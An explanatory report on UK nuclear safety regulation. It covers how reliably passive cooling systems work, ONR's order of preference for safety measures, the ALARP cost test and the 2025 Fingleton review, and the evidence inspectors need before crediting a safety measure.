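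Fouling, the build-up of deposits, narrows the pipes and insulates the surfaces of a heat exchanger. It happens slowly and may go undetected while the system stands idle. In *Passive Safety System Reliability*, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, observes that passive equipment tends to degrade gradually instead of failing outright, which makes monitoring more important than it has been for existing reactors. People can also cause similar problems quickly. WENRA mentions foreign objects, such as tools, that workers leave behind during construction.

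Unexpected temperatures can weaken a system even when it is clean and full of water. Suppose a surface at 60 °C loses heat to outside air, which the designer assumed would be at 20 °C. If the air reaches 40 °C, the temperature difference halves and the surface loses heat at roughly half the intended rate. The surface then gets hotter until it loses heat as fast as it receives it, perhaps at a temperature the designer did not allow for. A fire in the building could heat the cold side of a loop. An earthquake could bend a pipe without breaking it and increase the friction. WENRA also wants designers to check whether active equipment, including equipment with no safety role, could disturb the flow.

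Computer models do not reliably predict how passive systems behave. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status Report on Reliability of Thermal-Hydraulic Passive Systems* (2024), which describes the state of knowledge in June 2020, includes an exercise in which teams from several countries modelled experiments on a large Italian test loop. The exercise showed that adequate predictions were hard to make. Experience from real plants is also scarce because, as WENRA notes, active systems often deal with a disturbance first, so the passive ones seldom have to run.

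### Estimating how often passive systems fail

An analyst can estimate a pump's reliability from records of how often similar pumps have failed. There are no comparable records of natural circulation failing because of trapped gas or a hot day, so researchers have to calculate or judge how likely such failures are.

The most established approach is called Reliability Methods for Passive Systems. The analyst chooses an accident and a limit, such as the highest temperature the fuel's metal cladding may reach. Next comes a list of uncertain quantities, such as friction or the initial water temperature, with a probability distribution for each. A computer model then simulates the accident many times with values drawn from those distributions. If M is the margin left before the limit, the probability of failure is

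P(failure) = P(M ≤ 0)

and the simplest estimate is the fraction of simulations in which M is zero or less. If the true probability is one in ten million, however, the analyst would need about ten million simulations to expect even one failure, and each may take hours.

Galushin and colleagues applied this approach to the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor from GE Hitachi. Its isolation condenser has three loops, any one of which can cool the reactor after a shutdown. Steam rises to heat exchangers in a pool above the reactor, condenses, and drains back by gravity. The system is passive, but its start is active because one of two valves must open before the water can drain.

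The researchers ran 93 simulations of a shutdown with one loop working. The peak cladding temperature averaged 569.40 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 0.05 kelvin. The limit was about 1,477 kelvin. Six statistical models fitted to these results all gave a failure probability of effectively zero. The researchers considered zero inappropriate, so they assigned one in ten million by judgement, based partly on the least likely component failure in their risk model and partly on a result for a different reactor.

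The simulations provide much less support for such a low number than the statistics suggest. On their own, 93 runs without a failure show only that the probability of failure is below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Any lower estimate assumes that the distribution keeps its shape hundreds of degrees beyond any simulated result. *Reliability Estimation Method for SMR Passive Safety Systems* (Tyrväinen, Immonen and Helminen, 2026) calls it "highly questionable" whether simulations can establish that part of a distribution.

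A margin of 900 degrees is still good evidence that the loop works under the conditions in the model. But Galushin and colleagues left out trapped gas, unstable flow and interactions between loops. In an earlier study, *Reliability Assessment of Passive Isolation Condenser System of the BWRX-300*, Trundle, Galushin and colleagues (2024) varied only five thermal properties of the fuel, none of which describes the loop. More simulations of this kind would not reveal a failure if the model contains nothing that could cause one.

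Galushin and colleagues also calculated that the whole system, including its valves and heat exchangers, would be unavailable about one time in four million with three loops available at the start, and one in 25,000 with two. The corresponding estimates in the 2024 study were about one in six million and one in 34,000. False signals that close the isolation valves, often while another loop is under maintenance, accounted for about 82 per cent of the three-loop figure. Most of the rest came from a shared fault in the heat exchangers. Assuming natural circulation was a hundred times more likely to fail raised the estimated frequency of core damage by only 0.6 per cent.

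The study may understate how much the passive part matters, because the researchers assumed that circulation fails independently in each loop. The three loops have the same design, and one cause, such as gas from the reactor, might affect all of them. If a shared cause stopped circulation in all three once in 100,000 demands, the system would fail about forty times as often as the study estimates.

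Tyrväinen and colleagues list the situations that a passive system could face and ask experts to place each one in a category, using simulations only where the answer is unclear. Their example is LDR lite, a Finnish research design for a small reactor that heats homes. Its reactor vessel sits inside a containment vessel, which sits in a pool, and heat passes outwards through the walls and the water between them.

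The experts put the chance that this cooling fails at one in ten million for an ordinary shutdown, and at one in a hundred with a leak at the bottom of the containment vessel. They assumed that it would certainly fail with leaks in both vessels and no replacement water. A single reliability figure for the system would therefore mean little without the conditions it applies to. The experts made most of these judgements without simulations, which is a weakness of the method.

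Both teams used one in ten million for the most favourable case, but neither calculated it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Tyrväinen and colleagues took the number from earlier work on similar systems, as an allowance for failures nobody has thought of.

Helminen and Immonen built a deliberately simple risk model of LDR lite losing its connection to the heating network, which they assumed would happen five times a year. To keep core damage from this cause below one in ten million per year, the passive cooling could fail no more than about once in 100,000 demands. Making the cooling a hundred times more reliable reduced the risk by only about a quarter, because failures in other systems then accounted for most of it. Making it a hundred times less reliable increased the risk 28-fold. Identifying plausible conditions that make failure far more likely therefore matters more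 than establishing whether the best-case failure rate is one in a million or one in ten million.

*EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis* (Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of a passive system's reliability can change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the analyst includes uncertainty in the model, its inputs and the surrounding conditions. It recommends that experts first rank the physical effects that matter most, and that analysts then combine failures of the physical process with ordinary equipment faults. Another method it reviews maps the combinations of conditions in which a system fails, then estimates how likely they are. This method makes the analyst look for failures, but it takes a great deal of computing.

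Regulators have mostly treated the resulting probabilities as supplementary evidence. According to Thornsbury and colleagues, regulators focus more on whether the system is robust and has adequate margins than on the exact probability. For example, an inspector would want to know how much gas, fouling or outside heat a natural circulation loop can tolerate before the fuel overheats.

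## The order of preference and how far designers must follow it

ONR ranks safety measures by how they work, with passive measures at the top and written procedures near the bottom. Inspectors use the ranking when a company could deliver the same safety function in several ways. A company may use a lower-ranked measure if a higher-ranked one would cost far more than the extra safety is worth. This cost limit has been in dispute since 2025, when a government-commissioned review accused the nuclear industry and its regulators of excessive caution.

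### The two lists

In the 2014 edition, the ranking is a paragraph of guidance under EKP.5, the principle on safety measures. It has five steps, and ONR says safety should come from characteristics "as near as possible to the top" of the list. In the 2026 draft, ONR shortens the list to four steps and makes it a separate principle, KP.7.

| Rank | 2014 edition (EKP.5) | 2026 draft (KP.7) |
|---|---|---|
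| 1 | Passive measures that do not rely on control systems, active safety systems or people | Passive measures |
| 2 | Active engineered measures that start automatically | Same |
| 3 | Active engineered measures that someone starts by hand after a fault or accident | Same, without the reference to a fault or accident |
| 4 | Administrative measures | Same |
| 5 | Mitigation, such as filtering or scrubbing (washing contaminated gas) | Not on the list |

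Neither list includes inherent safety, because both rank ways of controlling a hazard, and a harm that cannot happen needs no control. ONR treats inherent safety as a separate aim, so a designer should look for a way to make the harm impossible before turning to the lists. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an ONR guide for inspectors last revised in October 2025, combines the two ideas. It ranks eliminating a hazard above reducing it, and reducing it above controlling it. Among controls, it ranks robust equipment above procedures, and measures that protect everyone above measures that protect one person, so a shielding wall would come before a lead apron.

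ONR gave no reason for the order in 2014. In the draft, it says it generally expects measures with more passive aspects to be more reliable, and automatic measures to be more reliable than those that people start or carry out. It cites no evidence for this. Making the order a principle gives it more prominence but does not change the company's legal duty.

ONR notes under both lists that a high-ranked measure does not rule out lower-ranked ones that contribute to defence in depth. For example, having a tank that drains by gravity is not a sufficient reason to leave out a pump that would add an independent barrier. A design with only one passive measure, however good, would satisfy the ranking, but a single failure could still lead to an accident.

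### Why mitigation cannot replace prevention

ONR does not explain why it dropped mitigation from the list, but mitigation fitted poorly because it describes when a measure acts, while the other entries describe how a measure works. For example, a concrete basin that catches spills from a tank has no moving parts and needs no power, so under the 2014 list it could belong at the top as a passive measure or at the bottom as mitigation, whereas under the draft list it is passive.

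The change could let someone who reads KP.7 on its own argue that the passive basin outranks an automatic system that prevents the spill. ONR ruled out this argument in 2014 by warning against treating mitigation as a substitute for prevention, but it has left that warning out of KP.7 and the draft principle on defence in depth.

The warning was worth keeping. A filter that captures 99 per cent of the radioactive material in the air still lets 1 per cent through, whereas a valve that stops the spill keeps the material out of the air. People in the room may receive a dose before the air reaches the filter. Designers also have to guess the size and form of the accident that the filter must handle. A company that fitted a filter instead of the valve would also have one barrier when it could have had two.

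### The argument for passive measures

ONR's reasoning in KP.7 takes only a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A passive measure depends on fewer things, such as signals, power and people.
2. A measure that depends on fewer things has fewer ways to fail.
3. A measure with fewer ways to fail is more reliable.
4. Designers should prefer the more reliable measure.

Passive measures by definition depend on fewer external inputs, but they also depend on physical conditions. A natural circulation loop, for example, needs fairly clean pipes, little trapped gas and a heat exchanger that is cool enough. An analyst who counted these conditions might find that the loop depends on as many things as a pump does.

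Fewer dependencies usually mean fewer ways to fail, but backups are an exception. A pump that can run from either the grid or a diesel generator depends on more equipment than one with only a grid connection, yet it can still run if the grid fails.

The step from fewer ways to fail to greater reliability is the weakest. If a measure works only when several parts all work, and each part seldom fails, the chance that the measure fails is roughly the sum of the chances for its parts:

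P(failure) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Removing a part removes its contribution to the system's chance of failure, which helps only if the other contributions stay the same. Suppose an automatic shut-off has a sensor that fails 3 times in 10,000 demands, a relay that fails once and a valve that fails 6 times. The shut-off then fails about 10 times in 10,000, or once in 1,000. A drainpipe that can fail only by being blocked, but is blocked on one demand in 100, fails ten times as often.

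The chance of failure also depends on how soon someone notices a fault. For equipment that stands idle until it is needed, the average chance of finding it broken is about half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. If a pipe blocks once in 100 years on average and someone inspects it every year, the chance that it is blocked when needed is about 1 in 200. If nobody inspects or clears it for 40 years, the average chance over that period is about 18 per cent. Active equipment often has an advantage here because operators can test a valve in seconds, while testing whether a passive cooling system would work in a real accident can be much harder.

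Preferring the more reliable measure makes sense only if the alternatives are otherwise comparable. A passive measure might have too little capacity or act too slowly. It might also do harm in normal operation, because a measure that starts automatically may be hard to turn off. For example, a cooling loop that always runs would draw useful heat from a working reactor.

The BWRX-300 study gives some support to ONR's expectation, because false signals to valves caused most of the estimated failures. But it does not test that expectation, because the researchers chose the failure rate of natural circulation by judgement.

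The order therefore makes most sense as a default. Early in a design, when changes are cheap, nobody has reliable failure data for equipment that does not yet exist, but an inspector can check the number of external dependencies from a drawing. Once the company has better evidence about the measures, that evidence should carry more weight than their rank in the order. ONR's wording, "in general" and "expected", allows this.

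### A tank that might overfill

Suppose a tank can hold 10,000 litres of radioactive liquid, and a pump fills it at 2 litres a second. If the pump fails to stop, the liquid will eventually spill onto the floor. The designer could deal with this in at least six ways.

| Place in the order | Measure | Conditions for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Above the list (inherent safety) | A feed supply of only 8,000 litres | The tank starts empty, nobody refills the supply, and no other pipe leads into the tank |
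| Passive | An overflow pipe near the top that drains into a spare tank | The pipe is clear and wide enough, and the spare tank has room |
| Automatic active | A level sensor that makes the feed valve close (a "trip") | The sensor, the signal and the valve all work |
| Manually started active | An alarm at 9,000 litres and a valve that an operator closes by hand | The alarm sounds, and someone understands it and reaches the valve in time |
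| Administrative | A procedure for calculating the volume and watching the level | The operator calculates correctly and pays attention during every transfer |
| Mitigation (2014 list only) | A filter on the air leaving the room | The filter is intact, and the fans draw the contaminated air through it |

The limited feed is the best of these because no failure of the pump can overfill the tank. However, this holds only if the tank has room for all the liquid that could reach it before someone empties it. If an operator refilled the supply and transferred a further 8,000 litres, the tank would overflow.

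With an overflow pipe, the tank can still overfill, but the excess goes safely into a spare tank. The draft treats the pipe as slightly less than fully passive because liquid has to flow through it. If the liquid contains uranium or plutonium, the spare tank also needs a suitable shape, because the wrong one could turn a spill into a criticality accident.

The trip has more parts, but a good design can make it less dependent on power. For example, a spring can close the valve when the electricity fails, so a power cut stops the feed.

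The alarm gives the operator 500 seconds (a little over eight minutes) before the remaining 1,000 litres of space fills. That may be too short if the operator has to find out what is wrong and walk to another room. In the 2014 edition, ONR asks for automatic measures wherever protection must be both reliable and rapid. It accepts that operators following procedures may be enough when the task is less demanding or there is more time. If the feed ran at 0.1 litres a second, the operator would have nearly three hours, and the case for an automatic trip would be weaker.

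The procedure ranks below the alarm because the operator has to notice the problem as well as solve it, whereas the alarm detects the problem automatically.

### When the lower-ranked measure is more reliable

Suppose the company claims that the overflow pipe fails only once in 10,000 demands. An inspector finds that solids in the liquid gradually foul the pipe, and the evidence supports no better than one failure in 100. The company has proved that the automatic trip fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The pipe still ranks higher because it is passive, but on this evidence the active trip is ten times more reliable.

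If the pump fails to stop once every ten years, the frequency of spills would be as follows:

| Protection | Spills per year |
|---|---|
| Overflow pipe, as the company claimed | 1 in 100,000 |
| Overflow pipe, as the evidence supports | 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic trip alone | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both, if they fail independently | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Choosing the pipe alone because it is passive would make spills ten times as frequent as choosing the trip. Having both is best, and ONR's note under the list allows it. The company should also try to restore the pipe's reliability, for example by widening it, flushing it regularly or filtering out the solids.

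The figure for both together is correct only if they fail independently. Solids that block the pipe might also coat the level sensor. If a shared cause like this disabled both on 1 demand in 10,000, spills would be about eleven times as frequent as in the table. A sensor that weighs the tank from outside would avoid this particular problem.

If the company relies mainly on the trip, it cannot build it to the standards of a backup for the pipe. In 2014, ONR told inspectors to consider both the order of preference and the importance of the safety function when they judge the choice of measure. Equipment that is the principal means of delivering a function in the most important category belongs in the highest of three safety classes, and its design, manufacture and maintenance should meet the standards for that class.

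### What "reasonably practicable" allows

Under ALARP, a company can reject a higher-ranked measure if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test goes back to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ONR reduces the test to two questions for inspectors: what more could the company do, and why should it not do it?

The company may count the direct cost of a measure and the profit it would lose during installation. If the work extends a shutdown that was going to happen anyway, the company may count only the profit lost during the extension. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, so a small business has to meet the same standard as a large one. The company should also count any new risk the measure would introduce. For the tank, a trip that often closed the valve unnecessarily might force operators to intervene more often in a radioactive area.

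For most decisions, the industry already has an accepted way of controlling the risk, so no calculation is required. ONR calls this *relevant good practice*, where "relevant" means suited to the particular plant and "good" means good enough to satisfy the law, which may be less than the best available. Formally approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards and unwritten industry practice. A company may do something else if the result is equally safe, and for a new kind of plant, existing practice is only a starting point.

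ONR's guide treats the Safety Assessment Principles as relevant good practice, whereas the ONR draft calls most of them "a source of potential good practice". The word "potential" could matter because, according to the guide, a company should not use a cost calculation to reject relevant good practice unless its alternative is demonstrably as good or better. If the order of preference is only potentially good practice, a company could more easily argue that it does not apply.

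### Starting from the safest option

When there is no established practice, or the risk is high or complex, ONR expects the company to compare options formally, which the industry calls "optioneering". The company sets out the problem and its constraints, lists the options, chooses the factors to judge them by, evaluates them and records its reasons. ONR wants the company to give priority to inherently safer designs and passive features, to consider partial measures and combinations, and to begin with the safest option.

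The choice of safety measure can depend on where the designer starts. A designer who starts with a procedure and considers adding an alarm, then a trip, may stop as soon as the design looks adequate, before considering the better options. Starting with the limited feed instead means having to explain why it is not reasonably practicable before moving down to the overflow pipe, and doing the same for the pipe before moving further down.

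Timing matters at least as much. Before construction, making the tank larger than its feed supply may require little more than a change to a drawing. Once the tank is operating behind thick shielding, the same change could require workers to cut into radioactive pipework, exposing them to radiation. The company might then reasonably choose a trip instead. ONR also allows a quick improvement followed by a better one, so the company could introduce extra checks while it designs and installs the trip.

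### What a safety measure is worth

Companies sometimes support their case with a cost-benefit analysis. In this illustration, with invented figures, a measure reduces the frequency of an accident by 1 in 100,000 a year for 40 years, and the accident would cause £2 billion of harm, including deaths, clean-up and economic losses. The expected benefit is

1/100,000 × 40 × £2 billion = £0.8 million

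This figure gives harm in 40 years' time the same weight as harm today. Discounting future benefits at 3.5 per cent a year would reduce it to about £0.43 million.

Without discounting, a measure costing £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the law lets a company reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so the analyst multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. No court has set the size of this factor. At the Sizewell B inquiry, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was higher. With a factor of ten, the company should be willing to spend up to £8 million.

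The company can use the same method to decide whether the tank should have an overflow pipe as well as a trip. On the figures above, adding the pipe would reduce the chance of a spill from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000,000. If a spill would cause £5 million of harm, the pipe is worth about £20,000 over 40 years. Suppose it would cost £50,000 in a new plant. A factor of three would justify spending about £59,000, so the company should fit it. A factor of two would justify only about £40,000. Fitting the pipe to an existing plant for £1 million would be grossly disproportionate even with a factor of ten.

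Such precise answers are misleading when the inputs are uncertain, as the reliability of a passive system often is. If the measure valued at £0.8 million reduced the accident frequency by only a tenth as much as assumed, it would be worth £80,000. ONR therefore treats the test as mainly qualitative. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a company's whole argument or as a justification for poor engineering.

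### The 2025 review's case against excessive demands

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued that the system often goes further than the law requires. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, wrote that regulators frequently make overly conservative decisions, and that companies add safety measures because this is easier than arguing with an inspector. Fingleton also described a ratchet in which the latest plant's design becomes good practice, companies and inspectors treat that practice as compulsory, and the next plant has to match it even though the risk has not increased.

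One of the taskforce's examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Some inspectors challenged its fuel-handling arrangements, citing a rule at Sizewell B that limits lifts to 30 centimetres. The alternatives they raised included a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original arrangements, after significant delay and expense. The inspectors' aim resembled ONR's advice to minimise the energy available for an accident, since a heavy load kept near the floor has less energy if it falls. But the building's layout made this very expensive to achieve, and according to Fingleton some of the alternatives would have increased risk.

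The same reactor was given extra high-efficiency filters for the air from its radioactive waste building and part of its fuel-handling area. Fingleton puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters reduced a person's annual risk of death by about 1 in 200 million, based on the standard risk estimate in radiation protection. For a reduction that small, it is hard to see how an expensive change could have been reasonably practicable.

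Both cases suggest that companies and inspectors can take good engineering preferences too far, but they do not show how often this happens. The taskforce chose the examples, did not reference the supporting evidence in order to protect its contributors, and said little about the inspectors' reasoning. In another of its examples, however, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did push back. It saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility. This suggests that existing law allows proportionate decisions when a company is prepared to defend them.

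The Fingleton review nevertheless recommends replacing the legal test of gross disproportion with a broader judgement of what is proportionate, including whether a measure might prevent a "desirable activity" from taking place. The current law is unsettled. Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the phrase "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. According to Fingleton, current practice uses a factor of ten when the risk is at the highest level ONR normally tolerates and a factor of one at the level where inspectors stop pressing for improvements. A factor of one requires no disproportion, and is lower than the factor of two that Locke suggested for low public risks.

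The overflow pipe passed the test with a factor of three but would fail with a factor of one. If lawmakers removed the bias in favour of safety, designers could more often choose a cheaper measure lower in the order, particularly where an active measure already provides most of the protection.

### How the government and others replied

Two days after the review, the UK government published *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of agreed principles drafted with companies and regulators. It says that reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable does not mean eliminating risk at any cost. It also warns that cautious assumptions can compound. If an analyst makes three assumptions that each double the estimated dose, the result is eight times too high, and the company may pay for protection against a negligible risk. The document tells companies and regulators to decide together when "enough evidence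 is enough", based partly on whether the risk is distinguishable from those of everyday life.

In March 2026, the government accepted the taskforce's recommendations but was more cautious about the legal test. Fingleton wanted to abandon the term "grossly disproportionate", but the government intends to define it in legislation (*Building our nuclear nation*, 2026). It promised to maintain the protection of workers and the public and planned to finish this work by the end of 2026. In a law firm's commentary, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) notes that the taskforce's proposal has important implications for health and safety regulation in other industries.

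A specialist in nuclear control systems, writing in Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, thought the taskforce's interim report made some valid points. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, researchers at the University of Sussex, were much more critical in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They argued that the government's programme rests on assumption instead of evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. The tank example supports them on trade-offs, because a lower disproportion factor saves money by leaving out measures that would have prevented some accidents, even if very rare ones.

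The government also promised an expert panel to define which nuclear risks are tolerable, with a report due by June 2026. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* at the end of September that these definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR has meanwhile published a policy describing relevant good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

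### Where inspectors stop asking for more

ONR proposed regulatory focus levels, which mark risks too low to justify an inspector's time, in response to the Fingleton taskforce's criticism that companies and inspectors treated the existing "basic safety objectives" as targets to meet, partly because of their name. The objective for a member of the public living near a site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, which is less than a hundredth of the average person's annual dose from all sources and about a quarter of a passenger's dose from a transatlantic flight.

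The old level came from a simple calculation. HSE regarded a risk of death of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for the public. Radiation protection assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5 per cent for each sievert (1,000 millisieverts):

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

By the same calculation, the proposed level of 0.1 millisieverts corresponds to a risk of five in a million. Yet ONR's draft still sets the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at one in a million, and the regulatory focus level is supposed to mark that boundary. ONR defends the new figure on other grounds, including the doses that people near nuclear sites could receive and how accurately anyone can measure them. These are reasonable grounds for deciding where to send inspectors, but they do not show that a risk of five in a million is broadly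 acceptable.

The level for employees who do not work directly with radiation would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 millisieverts a year. Two levels for doses from design basis faults would also rise, from 0.1 to 0.5 millisieverts on site and from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts off site.

The draft's instruction not to seek improvements below these levels is slightly firmer than the October 2025 guide, in which ONR says it "will not usually seek" them. The taskforce wanted to go further and have the government direct regulators to treat such risks as already ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. Under the draft, the company's duty continues below these levels, but ONR would be much less likely to raise the matter if the company ignored a cheap and effective measure.

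Under the new rule, an inspector who thinks a passive measure would be better than an active one should not press for it if the plant is below the focus level. But whether a plant is below that level often depends on how reliable the company says its existing measures are.

Suppose a spill from the tank would give a worker a dose of 50 millisieverts. For a single accident of this size, the draft's focus level is once in 10,000 years. If the overflow pipe is the only protection and fails once in 10,000 demands, as the company first claimed, spills happen once in 100,000 years and the inspector should not ask for improvements. If it fails once in 100 demands, spills happen once in 1,000 years and the inspector can ask why the tank has no trip. ONR applies the rule only where the company's estimate of the risk is credible, so the inspector has to examine the claim about the pipe before deciding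 whether to ask for improvements.

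## What inspectors require before they credit a safety measure

ONR expects a company to prove that every safety measure it relies on works, and to prove it more thoroughly when more depends on the measure. A measure's rank in the order of preference is not evidence that it works, as the fouled overflow pipe showed.

Suppose a company designs a reactor with two identical natural circulation loops. Each starts when a valve opens automatically, and either can remove all the decay heat after a shutdown. The company claims in its safety case that this passive system will do so if the normal cooling fails. To test that claim, an inspector would start by assessing the safety function and finish by assessing the condition of the pipes decades later.

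### From safety function to safety class

The company first identifies the safety function, here the removal of decay heat, and assigns it to a category. Category A is for functions that play a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B is for those that make a significant contribution, and Category C is for all other safety functions. The category depends mainly on what would happen if nothing performed the function and on how often the plant will need it. Removing decay heat belongs in Category A because the fuel would eventually melt without cooling.

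ONR tells companies to ignore backups when they choose the category. Otherwise a company could add a second loop, argue that losing one loop was now less serious, and use the lower category to justify building both less carefully.

The company then gives a class to the equipment that performs the function. Both editions describe the same three classes.

| Class | Role of the equipment | Example |
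|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal means of performing a Category A function | The loops, if they are the main protection when normal cooling fails |
| 2 | Significant contribution to a Category A function, or principal means of performing a Category B function | The loops, if they back up a pumped emergency system |
| 3 | Any other contribution to a safety function | A display that helps operators follow the water temperature |

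ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, classes equipment as a safety system by what it does when something goes wrong, so a passive structure can qualify. ONR gives the example of an overflow with a catch tank, much like the pipe and spare tank described earlier. The label does not imply any particular standard of reliability.

A safety system also includes everything it needs to work. For the loops, that includes the pipes, the valves, the sensors that detect the loss of cooling and the electronics that send the signal. The company cannot put the pipes in Class 1 and buy ordinary valves. It can leave out a supporting service whose failure would do no harm. If the valves spring open when the electricity fails, for example, the power supply that operates them does not have to meet the highest standard.

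The class affects the choice of materials and design methods, how the company buys and makes the equipment, and how often people inspect it. ONR's *Design Safety Assurance* (2023) justifies this grading by noting that designers have limited time and money, which they should spend on the most dangerous hazards.

A measure's safety class also determines which technical codes apply. For Classes 1 and 2, ONR looks for recognised codes, preferably written for the nuclear industry. A code for pressure pipework specifies details such as pipe thickness and weld quality. Following it helps to show that a natural-circulation loop will hold water, but not that the water will circulate fast enough. Where no code fits, ONR wants the company to adapt one written for similar equipment of similar importance. If that is impossible, the company has to rely on experience, tests and analysis, as it would for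 much of the case for natural circulation.

### Qualification, commissioning and testing in service

*Qualification* means showing that equipment will do its job in all the conditions described in the safety case, throughout its working life. For example, one of the loop's valves might have to open in hot steam after 30 years of radiation have hardened its seals. In 2014, ONR said qualification should include a physical demonstration that each item works in the relevant conditions and within the time allowed, but in the draft, ONR asks for this "where practical".

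Manufacturers should also *type test* equipment before installation, under conditions at least as demanding as its design limits. The draft again adds "where appropriate". The tests are meant to reveal design faults and confirm that the factory can make the item properly.

Commissioning tests then check the plant as built. Even a correctly designed loop can be built with a pipe that slopes the wrong way and traps gas. ONR wants as much testing as practicable before radioactive material arrives, starting with single components and ending with whole systems. For the loops, engineers could heat the water with the main pumps, stop them, open the valves and measure the flow. The results would be a baseline for later comparison, and the company would have to revise the safety case if the flow were lower than predicted. In 2014, ONR warned companies not to use commissioning as the main way of finding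 errors, because earlier checks should have removed them.

A successful commissioning test is weak evidence that the same loop will work 20 years later. In both editions, ONR therefore expects regular tests of the complete system while the plant is in service. Inspections have to be frequent enough to find deterioration before the equipment fails. The company should also inspect equipment after any event that might have damaged it, such as an earthquake.

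To account for ageing, ONR asks the company to estimate the safe working life of important equipment at the design stage, leave a margin beyond the period of intended use, and measure anything that could change with time. Suppose the safety case allows friction in a loop to double, and deposits add 5 per cent of the original friction each year. The loop would reach its limit after 20 years, well within the life of a reactor meant to run for 60. Regular measurements would reveal the build-up early enough for the company to clean the pipes, and would show if it was faster than expected.

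### When nobody can test the real accident

A complete test of the cooling claim would require disabling the normal cooling of a reactor full of hot fuel on the hottest day of the year, perhaps with a broken pipe as well. No company would do this, and ONR does not ask for it. Both editions allow substitutes under general rules that ONR did not write specifically for passive cooling.

If a company cannot type-test a component in the worst conditions, it should justify the component's performance using existing test results and further analysis. If a full test in service is not reasonably practicable, the company should find "an equivalent means of functional proving". For the loops, workers might open each valve during a shutdown, measure the resistance of the pipes, check the high points for gas and look for deposits in the heat exchangers. Together with a sound model of the flow, these checks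 can show that a loop is still in the condition in which engineers predicted it would work, though none of them shows that it will remove the heat.

In 2014, ONR also covered especially difficult cases in which people cannot test, inspect or monitor equipment as its claimed reliability requires. The company must then add design measures to compensate, or show that the equipment will perform adequately over the long term without them. The corresponding principle in the draft omits this option. It is unclear whether ONR means to be stricter or has shortened the text.

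Experiments away from the reactor can supply some of the missing evidence. In the draft, ONR explains what it expects of experiments that support a new process, and much of this suits a new cooling system. The experiment should resemble the final design closely enough in geometry, heat and motion, and should cover foreseeable changes in conditions and possible malfunctions. If a full-scale radioactive experiment is impossible, ONR may accept a full-scale one without radioactive material, a small-scale radioactive one, or both.

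An obvious way to test natural circulation is to build a rig with electric heaters in place of fuel. A half-height rig would have half the driving pressure for the same difference in density. A full-height rig with narrower pipes would avoid that problem, but the water would meet more friction and lose more heat through the pipe walls. The company would have to calculate how these differences affect the result. If the experiment reveals unstable flow, ONR expects the designers to allow for it or choose another design.

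### Validating the computer model

The company needs a computer model to apply the rig's results to the reactor. In both editions, ONR wants the company to validate the model for each use in the safety case, where possible by comparing its predictions with experiments or experience. Correctly predicting the flow from a powerful pump does not validate a model for natural circulation, where small errors in friction or density matter more.

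ONR also expects the company to state the limits within which the model and its data are valid, and to justify any use beyond them. If the rig ran with outside air at up to 35 °C, for example, a prediction for 45 °C is an extrapolation. The company could extend the tests, or explain why nothing important changes over those ten degrees.

Sensitivity studies show which assumptions matter. An analyst might double the friction, then separately make the outside air hotter, and see how close the fuel comes to its temperature limit. If doubling the friction barely affects the fuel, the inspector can spend less time on the friction data, but if a small amount of trapped gas stops the flow, the company needs much better evidence about gas.

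Where no suitable experiment exists, ONR may accept comparison with a different model instead. This is weaker evidence, because two models can agree while leaving out the same effect. The BWRX-300 researchers, for instance, left trapped gas out of their model. A second model without gas could have confirmed their result, but that agreement would not show whether the result holds for a loop that contains gas.

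In 2014, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asked for independent checks of models using different methods where possible, even when experiments had already supported the models. It also asked for additional independent analysis whenever results were sensitive to modelling assumptions. The draft's principles on models still require validation and quality control but omit both requests, so a company following them could more easily rely on a single model.

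### How much reliability the company may claim

The company also has to say how often the cooling system might fail. ONR's guide *Safety systems* explains how to work out the reliability a plant needs. The analyst estimates how often a fault will require protection, then compares this with the acceptable frequency of the resulting accident. To stop any one type of accident from dominating the risk, the guide allows each type no more than about a tenth of the total.

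Suppose normal cooling fails once in ten years, and a failure of the loops as well would expose someone off the site to more than 1,000 millisieverts. In both editions, the stricter of ONR's two levels for all such accidents at a facility is one in a million per year. A tenth of this is one in ten million. The required probability of failure for the protection is therefore

0.0000001 per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 0.000001

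or one failure in a million demands.

The company could try to relax this requirement by arguing that the loops are needed less often, but ONR allows this only when the condition the argument relies on has no link to the fault. For example, one loop might be inadequate only when the air is above 40 °C, which happens on one day in 1,000. If such heat had no effect on normal cooling, cooling would be lost during it only once in 10,000 years. But a heatwave can also cause power cuts. If it made the loss of normal cooling 20 times as likely, the combination would occur once in 500 years. ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which an analyst divides one fault into many rare ones until each looks negligible.

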